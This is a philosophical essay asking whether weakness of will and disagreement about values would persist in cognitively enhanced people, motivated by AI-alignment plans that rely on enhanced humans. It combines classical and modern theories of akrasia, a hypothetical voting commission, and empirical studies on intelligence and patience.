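# Whether weakness of will and disagreement about values survive cognitive enhancement

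## The question, its terms and a working example

People often do what they judge to be wrong, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. They also disagree about what is wrong. This disagreement is value divergence when it concerns what people value for its own sake and not merely the facts. Both look like limitations of ordinary human minds, so cognitive enhancement (any improvement of reasoning, memory, knowledge or foresight beyond a person's usual level) might remove them. Whether it would is an open question, and the answer may differ between the two.

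Several proposals for the long-term future, most of them about artificial intelligence, depend on the answer, because they leave decisive moral choices to people with improved minds. The website If Anyone Builds It argues for shutting down the race towards AI systems that far surpass human beings. Its page *Why would making humans smarter help?* proposes raising the intelligence of some researchers until they can solve the alignment problem, which is how to build such systems so that they reliably pursue good ends. According to the page, the researchers' motives should cause no major trouble, since they would keep the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, but they should be visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. A forum essay, *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, proposes connecting a small group, selected for kindness,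 to brain-computer interfaces and trusting them to take one decisive step that secures the future. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a plan in which a very powerful AI would work out what humankind would wish for if it knew more and thought better, and would act on that without changing anyone's brain.

Nobody knows how much depends on such choices, but some people have offered guesses. In a forum discussion of *decoupling deliberation from competition*, one participant thought that humanity could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value because people fail to deliberate correctly about what they want. Another put the loss at about 10% from "easy" failures alone, meaning those that the wisest living people could avoid. These are offhand estimates, but even the lower one would be an enormous loss.

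### Akrasia, value divergence and enhancement

Akrasia is acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best or right to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, the word is Greek for lack of self-control, and philosophers have often treated "akratic" and "weak-willed" as synonyms. But Richard Holton reserves "weakness of will" for giving up a resolution too readily. Discussions usually start from Donald Davidson's definition, which the encyclopedia entry *Weakness of Will* quotes. A person acts akratically if she does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. Many writers add that the act must be free, which rules out irresistible urges, and that she must hold the judgement at the moment of acting, which rules out a change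 of mind.

The entry borrows an example from Michael Bratman. Sam sits by a bottle of wine late at night. He knows that another glass will give him a headache and that he needs to be rested for an important task in the morning. He judges that it would be better to abstain, but he pours the glass anyway. Most philosophers now accept that people can act against their better judgment in this way, though Socrates denied it.

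The definition does not require the judgement to be correct. Someone who fails to act on vicious principles is also akratic, and may behave well as a result. A cure for akrasia would make people act on their judgement, so it would improve their conduct only when that judgement is sound.

Value divergence is a difference between people in what they value for their own sake, or the growth of that difference over time. If two doctors both simply want the patient to live but disagree about whether a drug works, their values do not diverge, and a good trial should settle the matter. If they agree about the drug but disagree about whether a few more months are worth the loss of the patient's independence, no trial will resolve their dispute. Some disagreements about values rest on hidden factual mistakes and would end if those mistakes were corrected. Philosophers call a moral disagreement fundamental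 if it would remain even if both sides had the same facts and reasoned without error.

*Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as "study drugs"* follows the neuroscientist Martha Farah in defining "cognitive enhancement" as the use of drugs or other brain treatments to improve normal, healthy cognition. This medical definition is too narrow for the plans above, some of which involve no treatment of the brain. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) define enhancement as the amplification or extension of the mind's core capacities by improving internal or external information processing. Their definition includes schooling, e-mail and academic peer review.

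The most ambitious form of cognitive enhancement is human intelligence amplification, a large increase in people's intelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay by a writer who works on the subject, suggests imagining a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius. The essay counts wisdom, good judgement and empathy as part of intelligence, but not kindness, emotional regulation, determination or conscientiousness. In practice the target is IQ, because traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase. The programme therefore doesn't aim to amplify the traits that most plausibly protect a person from akrasia, and they could improve only as a side effect.

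In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) replies to people who want better values instead of more cleverness that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult cognitive tasks, and that even values depend on understanding. This is the strongest general reason to hope that enhancement would help, but it applies more to disagreement and bad judgement than to akrasia, which Sam has despite understanding his situation perfectly well.

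### Four kinds of enhancement

**Biological enhancement** changes the brain itself, through drugs, stimulation or genes. According to *Beyond attention*, 14% of people in the latest global survey had taken drugs such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) in the past year to improve their cognitive performance, up from 5% in 2015, although it is doubtful that the drugs work for this purpose. One experimental paper is titled *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*. *Beyond attention* itself reports that the same drug reduced dishonesty in healthy adults. The two experiments measured different things and together are only weak evidence, but they give some reason not to assume that conduct can improve only through better thinking.

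Companies sell a modest version of the genetic route. They score the embryos from a cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for many traits, including intelligence, and the parents choose which to implant. A fertility specialist stresses in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* that this selects among existing embryos and does not alter their genes. The size of the benefit is in dispute. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company Nucleus Genomics advertises a gap of 14 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. In its own document, the company claims a gain of about 7 points over an average embryo, which is the relevant comparison, or about 5 with a batch of five. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* estimated these gains at about 3 and 2.5 points respectively. The American Society for Reproductive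 Medicine calls such screening unproven and advises against clinical use. An opinion piece, Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, adds that many of the supposedly genetic effects in these scores reflect region and social circumstances.

Even if the company is right, an amplification of 30 to 50 points is roughly four to seven times what it offers. The method also works only on people who do not exist yet, so a child selected this year could not sit on any commission before the mid-2040s.

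**Training**, which includes education, meditation and memory techniques, is the oldest kind of enhancement and plainly exists. Bostrom and Roache contrast it with the drugs of their day, which typically improved test scores by 10 to 20%. Memory techniques can improve performance on a particular task by 1,000% or more, but they don't help with other tasks, whereas a drug that improves working memory should help with everything that uses it. It is also uncertain whether training in one skill improves moral decisions, for example whether a person who has trained herself to spot fallacies is any better at resisting a bribe.

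**AI assistance** puts the additional reasoning in a machine that the person consults, without changing the brain. It also exists already, and tools of this kind had outpaced biological enhancement when Bostrom and Roache wrote, before anyone could ask a language model to check an argument. The combination of person and machine improves, but the person who finally casts the vote has the same self-control as before, unless the assistant works on that as well.

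Unlike the others, **hypothetical idealisation** enhances nobody. Philosophers imagine what a person would want with full information and unlimited time to reflect, and treat the answer as evidence of what she really values or of what is good for her. In Yudkowsky's introductory example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. It is natural to say that Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never an appropriate reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what a suitably extrapolated Fred would want.

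The correction about the boxes supplies a fact, and the correction about Steve removes a motive. Yudkowsky's formula covers both: what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Its last clause removes much of akrasia by definition, since few people wish to be weak-willed. No drug or embryo score guarantees that people will become more like who they wish they were, so a conclusion about idealised people does not carry over to merely enhanced ones. The formula does not remove disagreement about values in the same way. Yudkowsky leaves open how far people's extrapolated wishes would agree, and he wants the AI to preserve options where they do not. Nobody can carry out the full extrapolation today, though people do a very simple version of it when they hand a friend the right box.

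### What it would mean for a failing to survive

A failing might vanish under enhancement, shrink, stay as it was or grow. Akrasia would vanish if Socrates was right that people act badly only through ignorance. There is some reason to expect it to shrink. Bostrom and Roache cite experiments in which people of higher cognitive ability cooperate more often and appear to look further ahead, though these are correlations within the ordinary range and may be weak evidence about people far beyond it. Akrasia would stay as it was if the pull of a nearby reward comes from a part of the mind that better reasoning does not affect. It would grow if cleverer people were better at finding opportunities they ought to refuse.

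Value divergence has the same range of possible outcomes. All careful reasoners might reach the same view, or only the disagreements that rest on factual error might disappear. People might also reason their way further apart from slightly different starting points. Yudkowsky himself thinks that versions of Fred who started out identical but then lived different lives would probably design different AIs.

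Enhancement raises the stakes of each lapse, so how often people lapse is only part of the matter. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the analogy of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The result is tolerable if the child also gains an adult's self-control, but disastrous otherwise, even though the child's self-control is no worse than before. Similarly, enhanced people could lapse half as often as the rest of us and still do more damage, so a plan can fail even when weakness of will declines.

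Progress on weakness of will does not guarantee progress on disagreement about values, or the reverse. In *Moral enhancement and moral disagreement*, Schaefer (2014) argues that disagreement about moral norms seriously threatens schemes that would push people directly towards particular moral views. Schaefer recommends helping people reason well and avoid akrasia (weakness of will) instead, and holds that we can justifiably expect moral improvement to generally follow. A society could eliminate akrasia this way and still contain as many moral camps as before. Each camp would then always act on its convictions, which might be worse for the others than when it sometimes failed to.

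### The commission

Suppose five highly enhanced commissioners must decide by majority vote whether to release a powerful new technology. It would cure several common diseases within a few years, but it also carries a one-in-ten risk of a disaster that would fall mainly on people not yet born. All five own shares that will make them rich if the release goes ahead.

Abbas wrongly puts the risk at one in a million, and would vote against release if she believed the true figure. Brandt knows the true figure and can explain why others call the release wrong, but he does not care. Costa also knows the figure. She sincerely judges that release is wrong and is free to vote against it, but she votes for it because of the money. Dube and Eklund have the facts right, and neither is swayed by the shares. Dube thinks relief for the sick people alive now matters more than a risk to people who may never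 exist, and votes for release. Eklund thinks the risk matters more and votes against.

The release passes by four votes to one. The four votes in favour look the same on the ballot papers, and the speeches may not distinguish them either, since Brandt and Costa are intelligent enough to recite Abbas's argument. Only Costa is akratic. The table shows what four possible remedies would do to each vote for release.

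| | Better facts and reasoning | Stronger self-control | Taking away the shares | A bargain with Eklund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas | Changes the vote | No effect | Helps only if the money biased her estimate | Unnecessary once she has the facts |
| Brandt | No effect | No effect | Removes his reason to vote for release | Works if it pays him |
| Costa | No effect | Changes the vote | Changes the vote | Misses the problem, since she already agrees with Eklund |
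| Dube | No effect | No effect | No effect | May produce a compromise, such as a delayed release |

Some of these remedies do harm when given to the wrong person. A device that bound each commissioner to her considered judgement would help Costa but lock in Abbas's mistake. More intelligence would make Brandt better at getting what he wants.

Improving reasoning alone would not stop the release. If Abbas's error were corrected, the release would still pass by three votes to two, and it would fail only if Costa's vote changed as well. Taking away the shares would enhance nobody, but it would change Costa's vote. That would leave two firm votes on each side and the decision to Brandt, who does not care. Enhancement might not correct even Abbas, since she is already highly enhanced and stands to gain from her error. tsvibt concedes that very smart people can warp their own thinking to believe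 false things.

Dube's vote also differs from the others in that it isn't wrong by Dube's own standards. Costa's vote is wrong by hers, and so is Abbas's once she learns the facts. Anyone who calls Dube's vote bad is either taking Eklund's side or claiming that there is a correct answer Dube has missed. Whether better reasoning would lead Dube and Eklund to agree depends on what kind of disagreement they have.

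Anyone judging a plan that relies on enhanced people can therefore start by asking which commissioner's problem it addresses: ignorance, indifference, akrasia or opposed values. The next step is to check whether better reasoners act on their moral judgements more often. For disagreement, they need to ask which disputes better reasoning could end even in principle, and then whether good reasoners actually agree more. They need those answers before they can sensibly choose what to enhance (reasoning, self-control or moral motivation) and decide how far an AI assistant can supply it. They can then assess particular plans, both those that give alignment research to more intelligent people and those that rely on what people would want after reflection. Finally, they can check whether the voting rules and other safeguards would still hold if Costa stayed weak-willed and Dube and Eklund never agreed.

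## Telling weakness of will from ignorance and indifference

Costa votes for a release that she sincerely judges to be wrong. Some philosophers have denied that anyone can freely do this, and would say that Costa has miscalculated, doesn't mean what she says, or couldn't help herself. Each account of weakness of will identifies a different fault, so they differ on whether better reasoning would change her vote.

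### Lapses as failures of knowledge

In Plato's *Protagoras* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1924), Socrates attacks the common belief that people often know what is best but fail to do it because pleasure overcomes them. He first gets his listeners to agree that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, so a harmful pleasure is bad only because it leads to greater pains or prevents greater pleasures later. "Overcome by pleasure" then just means "overcome by good", and Socrates thinks it ridiculous to say that someone does evil because good overcomes him. On his account, the person accepts a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good. Nobody would do that knowingly, so the person must have misjudged their sizes, much as we misjudge the size of objects because they look larger when they are near. Socrates's remedy is an art of measurement that corrects for distance, and he concludes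 that "yielding to oneself is nothing but ignorance".

If Socrates is right, enough cognitive enhancement would eliminate akrasia, because someone who measured goods accurately would never choose the smaller one. But his argument depends on there being only one kind of good. If money and other people's safety are good in different ways, Costa can know that safety matters more and still want the money. The argument also works only if correcting someone's estimate of a good corrects their attraction to it, and the comparison with eyesight suggests otherwise. A distant tower still looks small to someone who knows its height, and a near pleasure may likewise keep its pull on someone who knows its true size.

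Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics* Book 7, objects that Socrates' theory conflicts with experience, since the person who lapses does not think the act good before passion takes hold. His own solution is that people can have knowledge without using it. Someone may know that dry food is good for everyone but fail to register that the food in front of him is dry. People who are asleep or drunk have knowledge in a sense, and Aristotle thinks anger and desire put us in a similar state. A person in this state may even recite the right principle, but only as an actor speaks his lines. So Costa's eloquent statement that the release is wrong would not prove that she fully knows it when she votes. As Tappolet points out in *Self-control and Akrasia*, this brings Aristotle close to Socrates, because it seems to rule out clear-eyed lapses.

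If Costa already has the knowledge, more information would not help her. She would need something to keep that knowledge active when she votes. Aristotle thinks foresight does this for hasty people, who lapse because they don't deliberate. If they see a temptation coming, they can rouse their reason in advance and resist. But a commissioner who has had months to study the question is unlikely to be hasty. Costa has deliberated and does not stand by the result, which Aristotle calls weakness and considers harder to cure. He also thinks people of quick temperament are especially prone to hasty lapses. He means temperament, not intelligence, but this is still a reason not to assume that people who think faster are more likely to stick to their decisions.

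Aristotle also distinguishes cleverness, which is skill at working out the means to an end, from prudence, which includes a readiness to act on what one knows. A clever person can still be akratic, whereas prudence rules this out by definition. Intelligence amplification in practice aims to raise IQ, which is much closer to cleverness, so the fact that prudent people are not akratic gives little reason to expect the same of people whom a treatment has only made cleverer.

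### From judgement to motivation

Modern philosophers have mostly asked how judging an act right is connected with wanting to do it. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from something separate, such as a desire to do what is right, which a person might lack. An externalist can say that Brandt judges the release wrong and doesn't care, but an internalist would have to say that he doesn't really judge it wrong and only knows what other people call wrong.

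*Weakness of Will* sets out R. M. Hare's argument for an extreme form of internalism. Hare held that the function of moral judgements is to guide conduct. To do that, a judgement must answer the question "What shall I do?", and only a command to oneself, such as "Let me vote no", answers it. So anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to vote no also commands herself to vote no. But to accept such a command sincerely is to carry it out, if the time has come and one is able to. Hare concluded that people always do what they think they ought to do, if they can. He explained apparent exceptions by saying that some people are psychologically unable to resist, as he thought Medea was, and that others say "I ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people would say they ought to.

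On Hare's view, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is certain to do it if able, because he does not count a judgement as sincere otherwise. This offers little reassurance for plans that rely on enhanced people. A planner would still have to find out whether the commissioners sincerely hold the views they state and whether they are able to resist the money, which are the same worries as before, described differently. Hare later imagined an ideal moral thinker, the "archangel", and listed its lack of moral weakness separately from its superhuman knowledge and powers of thought.

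Most philosophers think Hare's two explanations do not cover every case. J. L. Austin described helping himself to two segments of an ice-cream dessert at a college dinner when there was only one for each person. He did not snatch or lose control of himself, and observed that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare partly conceded this in 1992, acknowledging that different things go wrong in different cases.

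Extreme externalism, the view that judgements about what is best have no special tie to action, is no more attractive. Hare pointed out that, on this view, failing to do what one thinks best would be no odder than failing to pick up the stone one thinks roundest. Michael Bratman makes a similar comparison with judgements about what it would be chic to do, which matter only to people who care about being chic. If extreme externalism were true, improving someone's moral judgement would improve her conduct only if she already cared about doing what is best.

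Donald Davidson looked for a position between these extremes. He accepted two principles that together seem to rule out akrasia. The first is that a person who judges one act better than another wants to do it more. The second is that if she wants to do it more and believes she is free to do either, she will do it if she intentionally does either. To make room for akrasia, Davidson distinguished the judgement that an act is better *all things considered* from the plain judgement that it is better. *Weakness of Will* explains this with Hercule Poirot, who can notice that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard did it. Similarly, Costa can judge that everything she has considered favours voting no without ever concluding outright that voting no is better. She does not contradict herself, but she breaks what Davidson called the principle of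 continence, that we should do what we judge best given all the available relevant reasons.

On Davidson's account, Costa has already weighed the reasons correctly, so improving her weighing of them would not help. She fails to move from weighing them to committing herself. A perfectly rational person would always make that move, so it is part of good reasoning in a broad sense. But intelligence tests don't measure it, because they end once the person finds the answer.

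Bratman's Sam, the drinker from the previous section, is a problem for Davidson. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, and that he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam has not judged outright that abstaining is best, but nothing in the story suggests this. Many later philosophers have therefore argued for a weaker connection between judgement and motivation. Alfred Mele holds that the strength of a person's desire can fail to match her evaluation of what she desires. *Weakness of Will*, a survey article with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, mentions a weaker internalism from Michael Smith, on which a person is either motivated to follow her better judgement or practically irrational.

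If Costa's desire for money moves her independently of her own assessment, she begins to look compelled, and it becomes hard to say that she votes freely. Gary Watson thinks weak-willed people cannot resist at the time any more than compulsive people can, but that we can blame them for not having developed the normal self-control that would have been enough. If Watson is right, better reasoning on the day of the vote would come too late to help Costa, who needed training in self-control years earlier.

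No version of internalism or externalism that allows for cases like Costa's guarantees that she will act on her judgement. Moderate internalism implies that she will have some motivation to vote no, but the money may motivate her more strongly to vote yes. Externalism does not guarantee even that motivation. So showing that enhanced people would judge correctly does not show that they would act correctly.

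Better reasoning might still reduce akrasia in another way, because people sometimes act against judgements that were wrong. Huckleberry Finn thinks he ought to hand over his friend Jim, an enslaved man, to the authorities, but he doesn't. In an example from Nomy Arpaly, Emily believes she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, discounts her growing unhappiness, and then quits on impulse when she had good reason to quit all along. Arpaly argues that such people act rationally without knowing it. Traditionalists reply that ignoring one's own conclusion is a fault in reasoning, however well things turn out. But both sides can agree that a better reasoner in Emily's place would have changed her mind about the doctorate, so quitting would not have been akratic. Enhancement should make this kind of akrasia rarer, though not Costa's kind.

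### Broken resolutions and approaching temptations

Richard Holton holds that a person is weak-willed when she unreasonably gives up a resolution, whatever she now judges best. A resolution is an intention she forms to defeat inclinations she expects to have later. Suppose I expect to feel lazy on Tuesday, so I resolve on Monday to run anyway. I am weak-willed if I then stay at home out of laziness, but not if I stay at home because I have broken my leg, since that makes it reasonable to give up the plan. Now suppose Costa resolves in January to vote no however high the share price climbs. In June the price has doubled, so she reconsiders and votes yes. On Holton's account, this is weakness of will even if she now believes that yes is the better vote.

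It is hard to predict how better reasoning would affect this failing. A resolution works by stopping someone from reconsidering a decision, and able reasoners are good at finding reasons that seem to justify reconsidering. They may also be better at recognising when a new reason is just the old temptation. And some resolutions should be abandoned. In one of Holton's examples, a person resolves, out of mere curiosity, to drink no water for two days.

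Philosophers disagree about how the failing Holton describes is related to akrasia. Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, argues that akrasia is more basic, and that broken resolutions are unsuccessful attempts to deal with it. There is also a dispute about whether Holton has captured what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (2010) tests this experimentally. According to the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holton himself later became less sure that he had.

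George Ainslie argues that resolutions come under such pressure because people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, meaning that the value they attach to a reward rises especially steeply when it is about to arrive. Someone can therefore prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are far off, but switch as the smaller one comes near.

Economists often use a simpler model, present bias, that has the same effect. Suppose a duty costs a person 6 units when she does it and brings good worth 8 units later. She gives full weight to whatever happens now, and multiplies the value of anything later by 0.6. When she plans ahead, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so she discounts both:

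- Planning ahead: 0.6 × (8 − 6) = +1.2
- At the moment of acting: (0.6 × 8) − 6 = 4.8 − 6 = −1.2

A person plans to do her duty but doesn't do it when the time comes. Nothing relevant has changed since she made the plan, and she isn't mistaken about the facts.

Impatience alone does not produce this reversal. Suppose another person multiplies costs and benefits by 0.6 for *each* period of delay. One period before the duty falls due, and two periods before the benefit arrives, she values the duty at (0.36 × 8) − (0.6 × 6) = −0.72. She still thinks it not worth doing when it falls due, so she may be selfish or short-sighted, but she never breaks a plan.

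Better estimates would do little to help the person with present bias. She does her duty only if she thinks the benefit exceeds 10, because 0.6 × 10 equals the cost of 6. If the benefit is really 8, learning this would not lead her to do her duty. It could even make her conduct worse, because if she had mistakenly believed the benefit was 11, she would have done her duty (6.6 − 6 = +0.6) and stopped once she learned the true figure. Becoming more patient would help if it raised the weight she gives the benefit from 0.6 to above 0.75. The next section takes up the empirical question of whether more intelligent people are more patient.

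Foresight helps more than accuracy. If she can predict the reversal, she has a reason to act while she still wants the duty done, for instance by arranging a penalty for shirking. An immediate penalty above 1.2 would be enough, but a delayed one would have to be above 2, since she will discount it too. So better reasoning can change what she does without strengthening her will, provided she uses it early enough.

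Ainslie also describes intertemporal bargaining, a method that needs no outside penalty. People treat today's choice as a prediction of their later choices, so a single lapse seems to threaten the whole pattern. In the model, each future duty is worth +1.2 in advance. If she believes that doing her duty today means she will also do it the next two times, and that shirking today means shirking then too, doing it today is worth −1.2 + 2.4 = +1.2. She is no more patient than before, but she sees more at stake. This may not help Costa much, because the commission votes on the release only once. She would have to see the vote as part of a wider pattern, such as whether she takes money to act against her conscience.

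Whether the reversal in the model is akrasia depends on what the numbers represent. If they represent what the person *judges* best, she has changed her mind by the time she acts. She shirks in line with her current judgement, so she isn't akratic, although Holton could still call her weak-willed if she had made a resolution. If they represent how strongly she is *motivated*, she may still judge that 8 outweighs 6 but shirk because the burden is near. That is akrasia, and it fits Mele's suggestion that near rewards can motivate people out of proportion to how much they value them. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from her choices alone whether she is akratic, but it would help to know what she sincerely thought when she acted.

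A reminder of the original reasons might help someone whose judgement has shifted, but an akratic person already accepts those reasons. A penalty arranged in advance could work on both, but it is easier to justify for the akratic person because it enforces a judgement she still holds. For someone who has changed her mind, it enforces her earlier judgement over her present one, and the earlier judgement may be wrong.

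The model may also be too simple for moral cases. Radoilska argues that the good an akratic person neglects can be more complex and different in kind from the one she pursues, rather than just a bigger reward that comes later. Such a good is harder to grasp and to feel attracted to, as writing a historical novel is compared with getting a drink. The safety of people not yet born is surely a good of this kind. If so, making Costa more patient might not be enough, since she may also struggle to feel the appeal of what she knows to be important.

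### How akrasia can turn into self-deception

Better reasoning could also reduce akrasia without improving anyone's behaviour, if people used it to rationalise. Alison McIntyre distinguishes two ways of breaking a resolution. A person who still believes the resolution was right is akratic. A person who decides, as she gives in, that it wasn't best to keep it after all is rationalising, and her judgement no longer conflicts with her action. McIntyre thinks it is typically more rational to give in while staying clear-headed about one's reasons, which she calls "a modest accomplishment", than to rationalise. If akrasia were always irrational and rationalising were only a minor fault, people would have a perverse incentive to rationalise.

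Suppose Costa becomes much more intelligent before the vote. She studies the risk assessments and finds real flaws in those with the highest estimates, but she examines the reassuring ones less closely and comes to believe sincerely that the risk is one in a million. Her position is now effectively the same as Abbas's. She still votes for release, but she is no longer akratic and feels no guilt, and stronger self-control would no longer change her vote. If researchers asked her whether she ever acts against her own judgement, she would truthfully say no, and they might record the enhancement as a success.

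Greater intelligence might make rationalisation more likely, because a more intelligent person would be better at building excuses that could convince even them. But it might also make rationalisation less likely, because beliefs seem harder than desires to hold on to against one's better judgement. Jonathan Adler argues that a desire can survive the judgement that one should not act on it, whereas nobody can keep a belief while regarding the evidence against it as decisive. A person who saw the evidence more clearly would then find it harder to rationalise. Even if Adler is right, though, this protection depends on the evidence, which is seldom decisive about the dangers of a new technology. Rationalisation would therefore be easiest on the questions that people most want to hand over to enhanced decision-makers.

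Aristotle considers the objection that weakness of will is worse than doing wrong out of conviction because it seems harder to reform. An argument could change the mind of someone with the wrong view, whereas the akratic person already has the right view and ignores it. As the proverb puts it, "If water chokes you, what will you wash it down with?" Aristotle replies that the akratic person feels remorse and is therefore curable, while the person who does wrong out of conviction feels none. The objection seems right about honest mistakes, which good evidence can correct. Aristotle's pessimism seems nearer the truth about people who deceive themselves, because they will handle each new piece of evidence in the same biased way.

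### Signs in the commission

The commissioners' votes look alike, so telling the commissioners apart requires knowing how they behave before and after the vote. One useful test would be to ask each of them, months in advance, to agree to vote no if an independent panel puts the risk above one in a hundred. The table shows what to expect from someone who then votes for release.

| | Estimate of the risk | Response to the proposed agreement | After the vote |
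|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Wrong, but changes with good evidence | Accepts, expecting the panel to confirm her view | Regret once she learns the facts |
| Indifference | Correct | Refuses unless someone pays him | No regret |
| Akrasia | Correct, even when it is unwelcome | Accepts, perhaps with relief | Regret without learning anything new |
| Self-deception | Drifts towards whatever makes the shares pay | Finds fault with the panel | Defends the vote and avoids new evidence |

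The table leaves out Dube, who accepts the true figure, openly defends the vote and would cast it without any shares.

These signs are fallible, and the ones that depend on what people say are the weakest. Brandt can imitate regret as easily as he recites arguments. A willingness to give something up is harder to fake, so a commissioner who tries to sell her shares before the vote gives better evidence of a conscience than one who makes a moving speech. Brandt might still sell if he thought a reputation for honesty was worth more than the shares.

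Honest error and self-deception are the hardest to separate, because in both cases the person sincerely believes something false. It would help to have the commissioners estimate the risks of several similar technologies, including some in which they have no stake. Someone who is simply bad at judging such risks should make similar mistakes throughout, while a self-deceived person should go wrong mainly where her own money is involved. Someone who looks akratic at the start may also not remain so. Costa may begin the year knowing that the release is wrong but persuade herself otherwise by the time she votes, and nobody will be able to show that her view has changed unless she recorded her estimate before she received the shares.

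## Checking whether better reasoners act on their moral judgements

Nobody has raised adults' intelligence by 30 IQ points and then observed their behaviour. The nearest evidence comes from people who score high on intelligence tests, people who study ethics for a living, and students who have just encountered a new moral argument. Researchers usually recorded what these people did, but only sometimes what they thought they ought to do, so much of this evidence bears only indirectly on weakness of will.

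### Intelligence and patience

In the last section's model, a person with present bias would do her duty if she gave more weight to later benefits. Psychologists measure something close to this weight by offering people a smaller sum now or a larger one later. People who will wait only for a much larger sum discount later rewards steeply. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, pooled 24 studies and found that more intelligent people discount less steeply, with an average correlation of −0.23. The type of intelligence test made no difference, and they found no evidence of publication bias. Still, intelligence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in discounting.

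In *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality*, Yeh, Myerson and Green (2020) doubted that the average applied to ordinary adults, because more than half of the pooled studies were of children. Only three of the others avoided special groups such as drug users, and one of those three found a significant correlation. Yeh and colleagues therefore analysed data on 1,206 healthy people aged 22 to 37, who chose between hypothetical sums, such as $100 today or $200 in a month. The offers were adjusted after each answer to find roughly which immediate sum each person valued as much as the delayed one. General intelligence, calculated from 11 cognitive tests, correlated with patience at 0.21 when the delayed sum was $200 and at 0.25 when it was $40,000, which supports applying the earlier average to ordinary adults.

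The results for the separate tests are less encouraging. Vocabulary was the most closely related to patience (0.25 and 0.27). A test of inhibitory control, in which people must ignore distracting arrows, was almost unrelated to it (0.02 and 0.04), and people who described themselves as conscientious were no more patient than others. If intelligent people were patient because they resisted impulses better, we would expect the opposite pattern.

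Later research has mostly confirmed the overall correlation without explaining it. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, a review by Keidel, Rramani and colleagues (2021), cites correlations of 0.17 to 0.28 from a longitudinal twin study and 0.27 to 0.31 from another large study. It also describes a study of 99 people in which intelligence no longer predicted patience once the researchers controlled for a disposition to think about the future and for executive function, the capacity to direct one's own thoughts and behaviour. That result fits poorly with the near-zero result for inhibitory control, a part of executive function, and 99 people are too few to settle the matter.

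A better imagination may not help either. Prompting people to imagine future events can make them more patient, but Keidel and colleagues report that, in two small samples, people with more vivid mental imagery discounted future rewards more steeply. This may be because they also picture the immediate reward more vividly.

Genetic studies also find a link between intelligence and patience. Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci*, compared the DNA of 134,935 participants from the testing company 23andMe with their answers to 27 questions about choosing between money now and more money later. The genetic correlation between steep discounting and intelligence was −0.39, so genetic variants that go with higher intelligence tend to go with greater patience. The genetic correlation with educational attainment was stronger,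 at −0.57.

These figures measure the overlap between genetic influences, so they can't replace the −0.23 in a forecast of how patient an enhanced person would be. Thorpe and colleagues also acknowledge that the figures don't establish causation. Patience might keep people in school, for example, and schooling might then raise their test scores. When the team removed the genetic influences that discounting shares with education, intelligence and executive function, discounting still had a genetic correlation of 0.24 with a tendency not to plan ahead. Raising intelligence presumably wouldn't reduce that part of impatience.

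### A rough extrapolation

IQ has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points, so a gain of 30 points is 2 standard deviations and a gain of 50 is about 3.3. Suppose that intelligence causes patience, that the relationship is a straight line however high intelligence goes, and that enhanced people differ from each other in patience as much as people do now. The average person would then become more patient by:

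- 2 × 0.23 = 0.46 standard deviations after a gain of 30 points
- 3.33 × 0.23 = 0.77 standard deviations after a gain of 50 points

If patience follows a bell curve, about 32% of people with the smaller gain would still be less patient than today's average person, compared with about 22% of those with the larger gain and 50% of people without enhancement.

The improvement is greater for a group that decides by majority. If five randomly chosen people each gained 30 points, the chance that at least three of them would be more impatient than today's average person would fall from 50% to about 20%. But the chance that all five would be more patient than that person would be only 14%, so a plan that needs every member to be patient would usually fail. A real commission would presumably select patient people from the start, and that selection might matter more than the enhancement.

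The assumption that intelligence causes patience is doubtful, because people with more money and education tend to score higher on both. When Yeh and colleagues held income and education constant, the average correlation between patience and the relevant tests fell from 0.18 to 0.12. This adjustment may remove too much, since intelligence could make people patient by helping them stay in education longer. But planners could not rely on that effect when treating people at 40, because the treatment would not give them the schooling or savings that make it easy to wait for money.

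The true correlation may also be higher than 0.23. Keidel and colleagues report that when people retake the test, their answers to these questions correlate with their earlier ones at only 0.5 to 0.8, and this noise lowers the measured correlation. The table repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.15, roughly a third below 0.23, and with 0.31, the highest of the later figures above.

| Correlation between intelligence and patience | Still more impatient than today's average after a gain of 30 points | After a gain of 50 points |
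|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 38% | 31% |
| 0.23 | 32% | 22% |
| 0.31 | 27% | 15% |

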